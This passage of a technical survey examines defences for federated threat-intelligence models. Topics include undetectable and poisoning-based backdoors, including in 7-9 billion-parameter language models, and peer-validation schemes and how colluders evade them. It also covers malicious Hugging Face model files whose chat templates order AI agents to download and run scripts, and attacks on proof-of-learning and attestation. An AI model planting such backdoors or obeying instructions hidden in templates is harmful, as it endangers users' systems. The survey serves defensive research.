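One of their constructions works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model checks the input for a hidden valid signature and, if there is one, outputs the attacker's chosen answer. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a feasible amount of time, and signed software updates rely on the same assumption. Even someone who has seen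 several manipulated inputs can't make another.

This construction hides the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the model. Another hides it even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain models that begin by computing random features of the input. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that is hard if, as cryptographers widely believe, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar construction, for networks with one hidden layer of random features, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

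The proofs don't transfer directly to a threat-intelligence network. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a customer who receives a finished model from one supplier, whereas an aggregator averages a member's model with others, which could damage the backdoor. They show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training, but this doesn't show that it would survive a merger with nine other models. Members also agree on the model's design, which may leave no room for a signature check. The CELEST detector has one hidden layer, but training adjusts that layer, while the proof for such networks concerns random hidden layers.

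Ordinary attacks may still be detectable despite this result. A member that flips labels or plants misleading log entries isn't using cryptography, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an October preprint, gives a mathematical reason why such backdoors are weaker. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by choosing the labels of training examples, and 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs should trigger it. A defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

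The proof offers limited reassurance in practice because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and having the model's weights doesn't provide them. It concerns working out a trigger rule from such examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who manipulate the weights directly, as a hostile member can, so it fits an outsider who feeds misleading traffic to an honest member better than it fits a malicious member.

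A network could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input before the model processes it, to mask small hidden signals. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those signals are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can use larger ones. In threat detection, noise could also obscure the small details that distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones.

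### When the network finds out too late

Since tests miss some attacks, a network may discover a bad contribution only after months of further training. The aggregator can't simply subtract the member's updates, because honest members computed their later updates from a model that already included the bad ones.

The simplest remedy is to return to the last global model from before the first bad update and train again without the member that sent it. To do this, the network must have stored each global model and must know reliably when the poisoning began. The network also loses everything it learned from honest members after that date, unless they still have the old logs and repeat the training.

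Storing the global models takes little space if the detector is small. At four bytes per weight, a copy of the CELEST detector takes up about 3 megabytes, so the 48 rounds of one day come to 144 megabytes. Storing every update from 30 members takes 30 times as much, about 4.3 gigabytes a day or 390 gigabytes over three months. That is manageable, but large models need far more space. For the largest model of the US national laboratories, the updates from three members would fill 390 gigabytes in a single round.

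DTrust keeps all the earlier global models but only the latest update from each member. That is enough to undo an attack discovered immediately, but to investigate one that began weeks ago, the server would also need the older updates.

Researchers have looked for ways to recover that take less computation than retraining. *FedRecover* (2022) uses information stored during the original training to rebuild an accurate model after the server has identified the malicious members. The server has to collect this history from the start, even though it may never be needed. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) describes complete histories as impractical and full retraining as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation. It proposes keeping only the malicious members' updates from the last few rounds around their detection, and using them to construct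 updates that counteract the poison.

*FedUP* (2025) goes further and needs only the weights from the last round before the repair. It works as long as fewer than half the members are malicious. Both methods save a lot of storage, but they suit cases where the attacker is still active when the server catches it. If a member poisoned the model in March and then behaved honestly until September, its latest updates might contain little trace of the poisoning.

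Repairing the model after a contribution is removed can also bring the problem back. The remaining members usually train for a few more rounds to restore accuracy, and *FedCARE* (2026) warns that this training can pull the weights back towards the poisoned model. To prevent this, it freezes most of the network, retrains only the final layer, and suppresses changes that point back towards the old weights. In a threat detector, these limits might also make it harder to relearn patterns that the honest members had contributed.

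An attacker could also plan for the repair, and *FedRecover* leaves open how well its method works against an attack designed with training, detection and recovery all in mind. Repairing the model doesn't reveal the threats it missed earlier. To find them, the members would have to run the corrected detector over their stored logs from the whole period.

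## Can members judge one another's models?

Members can check one another's models without a trusted server, and a shared record can expose a member that lies about its checks. But most such systems reward agreement with the other members, and they fail when too many members collude.

Most of the checks described so far rely on a central server. In DTrust, for instance, the server decides whether a member's update caused the damage and removes the member if it did. A dishonest server could use that power to discard a competitor's updates or let a harmful one through. It also receives every update, and the CTU-13 tests showed that updates can reveal which members face the same attacker. Banks may not want a rival to run the server and learn this, and states may be even less willing to let a neighbour run it. An intruder could also take over an honest server and would then control the global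 model.

In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) argue that the members of a network without a server have to decide three things themselves: whether a member formed its update honestly, whether others can trust the verdict on that update, and what happens to a member that fails. In practice, the network needs a way to choose validators (the members who test or score updates), a scoring rule, a record that no member can change alone, and a procedure for penalties and appeals.

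Random selection stops members from picking friendly validators, but in a small network, colluding members can still get a majority on the panel by chance. Suppose three of ten members collude and the network draws a panel of three validators each round. The colluders will have a majority 18 per cent of the time, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds is 87 per cent. A panel of five reduces the risk to 8 per cent per round, but requires more work from the members.

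### How SeCTIS works

Arikkat, Cihangiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *SeCTIS*, describe a system built for sharing threat intelligence. It uses a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers keep matching copies. Each round works as follows:

1. Every member trains the global model on its own data, uploads the resulting local model to shared storage and records the file's hash on the blockchain.
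2. The system picks validators at random from among the members.
3. Each validator runs all the local models on its own test data and publishes their outputs.
4. Each validator also publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it tested every model on the same entries in the same order. The proofs don't reveal the entries.
5. A randomly chosen member calculates a trust score and a reputation for each model, then merges the models with the highest reputations.

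The trust score depends on how close a model's outputs are to the centre of all the models' outputs:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{d\in S_j}\lVert p_i(d)-c(d)\rVert,\qquad T_i=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j\in V}P_{ij}$$

Here $p_i(d)$ is the list of probabilities, one per class, that model $i$ gives for log entry $d$, and $c(d)$ is the most central of all the models' lists. $S_j$ is the test set of validator $j$, $V$ is the set of validators, and $T_i$ is the trust score of model $i$. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so validators don't have to label their test data.

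The reputation $R_i$ combines the new trust score with the member's past:

$$R_i^t=(1-\alpha)\,R_i^{t-1}+\alpha\,T_i^t$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much a member's latest trust score affects its reputation. Suppose a member with a reputation of 0.95 sends a model with a trust score of 0.50. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, its reputation falls to 0.905. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it falls to 0.725. A larger $\alpha$ lowers an attacker's reputation faster, but it also lowers an honest member's reputation more after one unusual round.

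The proofs stop a validator from testing a rival's model on harder data than the other models, substituting a different model or inventing the outputs. In trials of this kind of tampering, the program on the blockchain rejected the altered proofs. But even for a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, a validator needed 83 seconds to generate a proof, and the preparations added about five minutes to a member's usual 100 seconds per round. Arikkat and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for organisations, though not necessarily for small devices.

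### Agreement is not accuracy

To test the reputation system, Arikkat and colleagues simulated ten organisations that classified network traffic into four types: Tor, non-Tor, VPN and non-VPN. Up to three members relabelled some of their VPN traffic as non-VPN. The system merged the seven models with the highest reputations. The table shows the results when three members mislabelled half of their VPN examples.

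| | No bad members | Three bad members, no reputation system | Three bad members, with reputation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN traffic misclassified as non-VPN | 8.86% | 13.05% | 9.12% |
| VPN traffic classified correctly | 88.42% | 84.36% | 88.35% |

The reputation system thus removed about 94 per cent of the additional misclassification. However, the test favoured the system in several ways. The data were evenly distributed, so honest models agreed. The system also merged seven of the ten models each round, which was the right number with three bad members but would discard three honest models every round in a network with none. When the bad members relabelled only 10 or 20 per cent of their VPN traffic, their reputations barely differed from the others'. The test also involved recognising types of traffic rather than attacks.

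More importantly, closeness to the centre measures whether a model agrees with the others, not whether it is correct. In the earlier example, one of ten members has discovered a new kind of ransomware. Its model gives a malicious request a 90 per cent chance of being malicious, while the other nine models give it 10 per cent, so the centre is at 10 per cent. On this entry, the nine wrong models get a perfect trust score of 1, and the correct model gets −0.13. An attacker who wanted the network to miss the ransomware would also get a perfect score.

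The effect on the average may be tiny. If only one test entry in 100 came from the ransomware and the models agreed on everything else, the discoverer's trust score would be 0.989. But that would still be the lowest score, so a rule that always drops the bottom three could exclude the discoverer.

### What validators need to see and hold

SeCTIS validators need every local model and some test data of their own. Three later designs have different requirements. In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), members train their own detectors of poisoned updates. *TrustFed-CTI* (Mrabet, 2025) combines several measures into a trust score. Abed and colleagues have validators publish the figures behind their votes so that other members can recalculate them.

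| Design | Updates a validator sees | What it needs to judge them | Who can check the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeCTIS | All | Its own unlabelled test data | Anyone can verify that every model faced the same test |
| FIDELIS | All | A public dataset and a shared detector | Every member, by running the detector |
| TrustFed-CTI | A central engine receives all of them, encrypted | Measures of quality, consistency, peer opinion and history | The engine |
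| PoCQ | Those of a few assigned members | Its own update and those it receives | Every member can check the size test; the direction test requires a challenge |

In FIDELIS, each member trains the initial model on a public dataset and summarises in 45 numbers how the gradients change from batch to batch. It repeats this many times and uses the results to train a judge model to recognise honest training. The judge is an isolation forest, an algorithm for spotting unusual data. The members test one another's judge models on clean public data, choose one by encrypted vote and use it throughout training. Each round, every member runs all the updates through the judge, and the network merges those that more than half the members accept.

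Carney and colleagues simulated networks of 50, 100 and 150 members who trained a model to tell cats from dogs. A quarter of the members mislabelled some dogs as cats. The judge usually caught 95 to 100 per cent of the bad updates in later rounds, but its F1 score was only about 0.70 to 0.75. These figures imply that in a network of 100 it would also reject some 15 to 20 of the 75 honest updates. The global model stayed above 98 per cent accuracy with up to 35 per cent malicious members. But the model had already learned to recognise images before the simulation began, and Carney and colleagues report no run without FIDELIS, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

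Another weakness of the vote is that a judge model passes if it accepts clean data, so one that accepted everything would get a perfect score. To rule this out, the members would also have to test the judges on known poisoned updates.

**TrustFed-CTI.** Mrabet's trust score for a member is a weighted sum:

$$T=0.30\,Q+0.25\,C+0.25\,R+0.20\,H$$

$Q$ measures whether the global model improves, $C$ is the cosine similarity between the member's update and the average update, $R$ is the opinion of other members, and $H$ is past performance. New members start with a score based on credentials such as security certificates, and have at most half the normal influence for five rounds. When selecting participants, the system also favours members who have seen different attack techniques.

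Weighting members by trust penalizes unusual members less than excluding them would. A hospital whose update was at right angles to the average would score 0 for consistency. If it scored 0.9 on everything else, its trust would be 0.675 instead of 0.9, and it would lose a quarter of its influence. However, the merging formula multiplies trust by the number of examples a member reports. A member with a trust score of 0.3 that overstated its data tenfold would have more than three times the influence of an honest member with the same amount of data and a score of 0.9.

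Mrabet claims that the system resists up to 35 per cent malicious members. That figure comes from a simulation of 50 organisations in which the attackers sent random updates. Such updates are among the easiest to detect, but accuracy still fell by 8.9 per cent. Accuracy fell by 5.7 per cent when 25 per cent of members poisoned their data by flipping a random 2 per cent of the labels. Some of the data were synthetic, including logs generated from descriptions of attack techniques.

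The paper also claims a 22.6 per cent relative improvement in accuracy over ordinary federated learning, but its own figures, 79.2 and 87.1 per cent, give a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or a relative improvement of about 10 per cent. Because a central engine still coordinates the scoring, rivals must still trust whoever runs it.

**PoCQ.** Validators in PoCQ need neither test data nor a view of the whole network. Each round works as follows:

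1. Each member publishes a hash of its update and the size of the change in each layer. For the 1.66 million weights in the tests, this meant four sizes.
2. Once everyone has published, each member sends its full update to four to six validators. The previous block of the ledger determines who they are, so anyone can check the assignment.
3. Each validator compares the update with the median of the others it holds. It votes to reject if at least two layers changed by less than a tenth or more than 2.5 times the median, or if the update points clearly against the median direction.
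4. The validator publishes its vote together with the figures behind it. The network counts the votes, weighted by the validators' reputations.

Members commit to their updates before they see anyone else's, so they can't tailor their own to the honest updates from the same round. Validation also took only 125 milliseconds per validator, compared with 1,530 for VBFL, an older design in which validators retrain each model on private data.

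Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on images of colon tissue, with 20 simulated members, four of them malicious, and uneven data. PoCQ rejected 93 per cent of updates with added noise and 91 per cent of updates with their direction reversed. But it rejected only 7.5 per cent of updates from the attack by Fang and others and none from LIE, both of which are designed to stay within the range of honest updates. LIE updates looked more normal than honest ones, with an average cosine similarity to the median direction of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. With this share of attackers, the two attacks did little harm to overall accuracy, but the tests didn't include a backdoor or an attempt to hide a single class.

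### Collusion and slander

Validators can collude with an attacker to approve its updates, or falsely vote against honest members. *SeCTIS* reports that three colluding validators out of ten barely changed the reputations. The colluders used an ally's mislabelled data as their test set, but the trust formula ignores labels, so the mislabelling should have had no effect.

A validator could attack more effectively by choosing test entries on which the ally's model behaves normally. The SeCTIS proofs don't prevent this, because the validator still tests every model on the same entries. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) treats such cherry-picking as a separate attack, and assumes that honest participants hold more than two-thirds of the voting stake in its checking committee.

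Systems that ask members to rate each other are also vulnerable to colluders who praise one another, as *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns. In TrustFed-CTI, peer opinion makes up a quarter of a member's trust score and comes only from members who have interacted with that member. Colluders could therefore raise their scores by dealing mainly with each other.

PoCQ removed every slanderer and no honest members in tests where three, six or nine of the 20 members voted against every update they received, whatever its quality. It caught the slanderers because their published figures contradicted their votes. A cleverer slanderer could invent a bad result for the direction test, which other members can't recalculate from public data. The rejected member can then challenge the vote, and the validator must disclose the updates it used. If the validator refuses or its figures were false,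 it loses its place permanently. A member that challenges a correct vote loses reputation.

This makes lying risky, but the appeal also exposes the updates of members who have nothing to do with the dispute, and those updates might reveal which attackers those members face. *LiteChain* (2025) proposes a different appeal, in which a dispute temporarily freezes the reputation and a randomly selected organisation reviews the record. Either procedure can correct a false calculation, but neither helps a member whose update was rejected because the validator correctly applied a rule that mistakes new attacks for poisoning.

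Any voting system fails if enough voters collude. A fixed group of validators can agree reliably only if fewer than a third are dishonest, so a network of ten can tolerate at most three dishonest validators and a network of four only one. False identities make this limit easier to reach, and *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes how equal voting fails when false identities outnumber honest voters.

PoCQ's comparison with the median works only while fewer than half of the members are dishonest. With eight of 20 members reversing their updates, the global model still reached 77.6 per cent accuracy. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2 per cent and the network rejected 96 per cent of honest updates. Combining attacks can bring poisoners closer to half of the remaining members. When six members slandered others and four sent updates designed by the method of Fang and others, PoCQ removed the six slanderers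 but none of the four poisoners. It also suspended four honest members, which left the poisoners with four of the ten remaining places, and accuracy fell to 67.7 per cent.

### Building a reputation and spending it

A patient attacker can behave well until the network trusts it, then send harmful updates. It can also alternate between honest and harmful updates. *FLARE* (2025), which proposes a reputation system unrelated to the older method of the same name, describes attackers who send harmful updates 30 per cent of the time.

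PoCQ's settings make this possible. Reputation starts at 0.5. Each round, the system multiplies it by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the network accepted the member's update or subtracts 0.1 if it didn't. Reputation stays between 0 and 1, and the system temporarily suspends a member whose reputation is below 0.1. If a member repeatedly had seven updates accepted and then three rejected, its reputation would settle into a cycle between about 0.60 and 0.17, so it would never be suspended.

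The member's three rejected updates would do no harm, since validators check every update regardless of reputation. The danger is that harmful updates pass the check, and reputation then adds to the damage because it determines how much each accepted update counts in the merged model and how much weight a member's votes have.

A high reputation also does not prove that a member is honest. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) found that under AutoDFL, another reputation system, malicious members who planted stealthy backdoors kept scores of up to about 0.85 when the data were uneven.

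Making reputation quick to lose and slow to regain limits this kind of attack. In simulations in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), a member that turned bad lost its reputation quickly, while one that reformed regained it gradually. But a hospital that sent a few strange updates during a ransomware outbreak would face the same slow recovery.

### The cost of having unusual data

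To measure how often validators exclude honest updates, Abed and colleagues ran PoCQ and two older systems on uneven data with no attackers. PoCQ excluded 0.5 per cent of honest updates, VBFL excluded 10 per cent, and LBFL, which also has validators retrain the models, excluded 81 per cent. The two older systems used the most permissive settings at which they could still train, so stricter settings would have excluded more.

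The difference also affected who could stay in the network. The table combines five trials with different attacks, each with 16 honest and four malicious members. It counts every member that a system excluded at any point.

| System | Malicious members excluded | Honest members excluded |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 |

PoCQ caught fewer attackers but wrongly penalized far fewer honest members. It permanently removes members only for provable violations, such as a vote that contradicts its own figures. An update that only looks strange lowers the member's reputation. If the reputation falls too low, the member is suspended for five rounds the first time, then for 10, 20 and 40. With half-hour rounds like CELEST's, suspensions would last between two and a half and 20 hours, which is a long time to exclude the only member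 with examples of a spreading attack.

PoCQ also preserves discoveries better than the median alone. An update that teaches the model something unrelated to the others' updates is at right angles to them, so it passes the direction test. If its size is also normal, the network includes it in the average. But, as with FLTrust, an attacker's update can pass the same way.

### What a blockchain can and cannot add

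Each block in a blockchain contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain after it. In a consortium blockchain, only approved organisations can take part, and they jointly control the ledger. Rivals therefore share a record of who submitted which model, who judged it and how they voted. Programs on the blockchain can also apply agreed rules automatically, and SeCTIS uses them to check the validators' proofs.

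But a blockchain can't establish that what members record is true. It can preserve the hash of a poisoned model as well as that of any other. A hash of the test data shows that a validator didn't change the data later, but not that the data describe real traffic. In PoCQ, when four free riders resubmitted an old update or copied another member's exactly, the network caught all four, because the same hash was already on the ledger. When they added a little noise to another member's update before submitting it, the hash changed and the network caught none.

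A blockchain also brings practical problems. Arikkat and colleagues note that public blockchains charge fees for running the necessary programs. A private blockchain may lack a service that supplies verifiable random numbers, which SeCTIS needs to choose its validators fairly.

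## Can a member prove who it is and how it trained the model?

A member can easily prove that it sent an update and that nobody changed the update on the way. Proving how it trained the model is much harder, and even a perfect proof of training would not show whether the logs were real.

### Signing an update

The member signs its update with a secret key, and the aggregator checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changes even one weight in transit, so a single signature confirms both who sent the update and that it arrived unchanged.

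The member should sign a short record containing its name, the round number, the hash of the global model it started from, the hash of its update and the number of examples it reports. If it signed only the weights, an intruder who had recorded the hospital's update in March could send it again in June, and the signature would still be valid. With the round number in the signed record, the aggregator can reject a record from another round. The signature doesn't prove that the number of examples is correct, but the member can't later deny having reported it.

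In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a specification for signing published models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. It can sign with its own key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that links a short-lived key to a login and records each signature in a public log. The log lets a company notice signatures that someone else has made in its name. A group of banks might prefer to issue its own certificates, because a public log would show who contributed and when.

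Without signatures, users tend to rely on names and popularity, which are easy to fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that installed password-stealing malware. According to The Hacker News (2026), the page reached the top of the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated those numbers. A user who required a signature from OpenAI's key would have rejected the file.

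In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes digitally signing a different kind of shared intelligence, a feed of patterns for recognising prompt injection. A single publisher signs each release with a key it keeps offline, so breaking into the download server isn't enough to forge a release. The matching public key is built into the detection software, so users don't have to manage keys. The only such feed Munirathinam knows of for language-model security is his own project's.

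Munirathinam calls the design federated, but it has a single publisher, whereas a federated network has to check a key for every member. Replacing a key requires a new version of the software, so if a thief stole the publisher's key, users who hadn't upgraded would keep accepting the thief's releases. The signature shows only who released the patterns, and his threat model excludes poisoned training data and attacks on the supply chain.

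### One organisation, one member

Signatures don't stop one party from joining under several names. John Douceur described this Sybil attack in 2002 and showed that, under realistic conditions, a network can't rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities.

False accounts are easy to create on open platforms. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports the security firm JFrog's findings on a November 2026 campaign. The attackers used 175 Hugging Face accounts to host 3,501 pages that led to malware. On GitHub, their accounts gave one another's projects some 340,000 stars, or about 200 per project. Most of the Hugging Face accounts dated from the year before, so a minimum account age would not have kept them out.

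In a network of ten members with equal votes, an attacker who added four invented members would go from one vote in ten to five in 14. That is more than a third, enough to break the agreement between validators.

A consortium can defend against false identities better than an open platform because it can admit organisations one at a time. It can check company registers, require a contract signed by a named officer, issue one certificate per legal entity and count subsidiaries of the same owner as one member. These checks make false identities expensive, but an attacker could still set up or buy a real company. They also don't show what a genuine organisation will do after joining, or whether an intruder will later take over its server.

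### Files that contain more than weights

A model file can endanger the computer that opens it, even if the model is harmless. The best-known danger is pickle, a Python format that can run code while a file loads. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner missed them, probably because of their unusual compression. The files were also deliberately broken, but the malicious code came before the fault and so still ran. The models seem to have stayed online for more than eight months.

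Newer formats avoid pickle, but attackers can still hide malicious code in them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times.

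The attackers used the file's chat template, a small program that prepares each conversation for the model, and the space after the last weight, which loading programs ignore. In two models from an account called Mir2k, that space held a Windows trojan, and the template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. In three models from another account, the template contained an order for AI agents to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the order appeared whenever the user's message contained "What is".

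The Mir2k account first published its models with harmless templates, then replaced them with malicious ones on 26 November. A check of the templates a few days earlier would have found nothing wrong, although the trojan was already in the files. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged nothing. A signature would not have helped either, because the same account could have signed both versions.

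Hashes did help to trace a copy. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that a model with the same hash as one of the malicious files was still available on Ollama, another distribution service, and had 173 downloads.

A threat-intelligence network can avoid most of this danger because its members agree on the model's design in advance. An update to the CELEST detector consists of about 750,000 numbers, or 3 megabytes, so the aggregator can refuse anything else. Düzgün explains that the loading program for the safetensors format similarly rejects a file if the weights don't fill it exactly. Language models in this format still come with a chat template in a separate file, so a network that exchanges them should use one agreed template and ignore any that members send.

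Even a plain list of numbers can hide malware. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that stored it in the least significant digits of a model's weights. However, the malware can't run unless another program extracts it, and averaging the weights with other members' weights would almost certainly scramble it. A strict file format therefore protects the aggregator's computer well, but it doesn't block weights that make the detector miss an attack.

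### Members that pretend to train

A free rider can sign its update and send it in the right format without training on any data. In 2019, Jierui Lin, Min Du and Jian Liu described a way to imitate training that is more convincing than adding noise to the global model. The free rider subtracts the previous global model from the current one and sends the difference as its own update. If a weight rose from 0.30 to 0.37 in the last round, it reports another rise of about 0.07. The difference resembles a real update because it is an average of what the other members learned a round earlier.

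Lin and colleagues look for such updates with an autoencoder, which compresses each update and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds typical updates well and unusual ones badly. The detector also checks how widely the numbers in an update vary. If the variation is random, an average of ten updates varies about a third as much as a single update, so a recycled average can look too smooth. The free rider can add noise to hide this, but has to guess how much.

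As with poisoning, an honest member can look suspicious. A bank that saw no new attacks in the last half-hour may send an update close to zero, much like a free rider that returns the global model.

Ownership watermarks instead show who helped to make a model that someone has copied. *Federated Learning Privacy Protection Collaboration Model* (Zhuang and Yang, 2026) describes one such scheme, FedIPR, as robust against collusion, further training and the removal of weights. Each member trains a secret pattern into the model. The pattern can be a string of bits that only the member knows how to read from the weights, or a set of unusual inputs to which the model gives prearranged answers. If a former member sells the model, the others can reveal their patterns and show that the sold copy contains them. The odds of matching a 64-bit string by luck are about one in 18 billion billion.

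A watermark is good evidence that someone who knew the secret took part in the training. It doesn't show that the member had any security logs, because embedding the pattern requires only the secret. A free rider could train its watermark into the global model and do nothing else, and a poisoner could add one to a harmful update. The version with prearranged answers is also a backdoor, though a harmless one. A network that allowed it would have to distinguish its members' watermarks from an attacker's triggers.

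### Proof-of-learning

To show that an update came from real training, a member can keep a record of the training and let someone repeat parts of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. During training, the member saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also records which examples it used in each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
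2. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the $Q$ largest changes between one saved set of weights and the next.
5. It asks the member for the examples behind those changes, compares them with the hashes and repeats the $k$ steps.
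6. It accepts the record if its own result is close enough to the saved one every time.

The last test is

$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k})\le\delta$$

where $W_{t+k}$ is the set of weights in the record, $W'_{t+k}$ is the verifier's result, $d$ measures the distance between them and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The verifier has to allow some difference because the same training gives slightly different weights on different hardware. It picks the largest changes because honest training usually moves in small steps, while someone who faked part of the record might need a sudden jump.

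The third step is easy in a federated network, since everyone has the global model that training started from. The fifth is a problem, because the member has to show the verifier some of its private logs. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of examples shown:

$$|D|\left[1-\left(1-\frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}\right]$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples, $S$ is the number of steps in one pass through them, and $E$ is the number of passes. Suppose a bank trains the CELEST detector on 60,000 log entries in batches of 100, so one pass takes 600 steps. The bank makes five passes, and the verifier checks the largest change in each.

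| Weights saved every | Storage per round | Steps repeated, out of 3,000 | Log entries shown to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 900 MB | 50 | about 4,800 |
| 50 steps | 180 MB | 250 | about 21,200 |
| 100 steps | 90 MB | 500 | about 35,900 |

Even the lightest check exposes thousands of entries each round. The bank can instead publish only hashes at first and leave verification until there is a dispute. An outside auditor, rather than a rival bank, could also do the checking.

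Jia and colleagues also designed the method for somewhat different problems, namely settling disputes over stolen models and checking hired computers that train on data supplied by the model's owner. They aimed to make a false record take at least as much computing time as real training. That would deter few attackers in a threat-intelligence network, because a small detector takes little computing time to train. A poisoner can also train properly on mislabelled logs and produce a valid record. The method would be more useful against manipulated weights, such as the update of −19 that overturned the average, because no sequence of real training steps would produce them.

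### How researchers broke it

The first attack came within months, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

The attacker starts with the finished weights and invents a series of saved weights leading up to them, each so close to the last that the difference falls within the verifier's tolerance. The attacker then alters training examples until they produce almost no change in the weights.

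Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with lenient settings. In one test, the attackers had saved the weights every 100 steps and allowed a tolerance of 10 per cent, although the verifier should choose both. The attack failed when the interval and the tolerance were ten times smaller. But the team, which included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, then broke the method more thoroughly. (Its lead author, Congyu Fang, is not the Fang behind the attack on Krum.)

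Their simplest attack requires no training. Suppose a weight is 0.30, the attacker wants it to be 1.30, and the tolerance is 0.01. The attacker writes a record with 200 saved values, each 0.005 higher than the last, and claims to have used a learning rate of almost zero. When the verifier repeats the training from any saved value, the weight hardly moves, so the result differs from the next saved value by about 0.005 and passes. The training examples in the record can be random. The attack works even if the verifier checks every step. A stricter tolerance would also reject honest members.

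A federated network could block this version by fixing the learning rate for everyone. The attacker would then need examples that produce almost no change at the normal rate, which Fang, Jia and colleagues consider difficult if the attacker has to save its weights often. They don't offer this as a complete defence. A second attack exploits the rule of checking only the largest changes. The attacker does a little real training in large steps and fakes the rest in small ones, so the verifier repeats only the real part. Choosing which steps to check at random would counter this attack but not the first one.

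Nobody has an exact model of the random variation in training, so nobody can set a tolerance that admits all genuine records and no false ones. Nor has anyone proved that a valid record takes just as much computation to produce when the finished weights are known. Fang, Jia and colleagues found no practical attack that exploits the finished weights in this way, but they conclude that a provably secure version must wait for a better understanding of how neural networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to attackers and use on very large models as open problems.

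The record may not show which data the member used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several sets of weights can fall within the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a related property, forgeability, which means that replacing training examples with others can produce almost the same updates. In principle, a member could train on poisoned entries and name harmless ones in its record. Publishing hashes of the data before training would make this harder, because the member would have to find suitable substitutes in advance.

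### Attestation by protected hardware

Attestation replaces the repeated steps with a signed statement from the member's processor. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or change. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The member would run the agreed training program there to read the logs and produce the update. The signed statement would include hashes of the program, the starting model, the logs and the update, and a fresh random number from the aggregator so that the member can't reuse an old statement.

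Unlike proof-of-learning, this doesn't require anyone to see the logs or repeat the training, and it has no tolerance to exploit. The program runs at close to normal speed and could count the examples itself. The method would also expose most free riders and manipulated weights.

The main weakness is that the member owns the machine. Companies usually buy protected hardware to keep a cloud provider from looking at their data, and they trust the provider not to open the server and attach equipment to it. In a federated network, the suspected member has the server in its own building. TEE.fail, an attack presented in 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, reads the traffic between processor and memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted signing keys from current Intel hardware and could forge statements with them.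 Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protection.

Some attacks need only software. Foreshadow, published in 2018, extracted the signing keys of Intel's earlier SGX system through a flaw in how the processor ran instructions before knowing whether they were needed. A member with a working key can falsely attest that it ran any program, and the aggregator will see nothing unusual. Manufacturers can repair such flaws with updates, so a network should reject statements from machines that haven't installed them.

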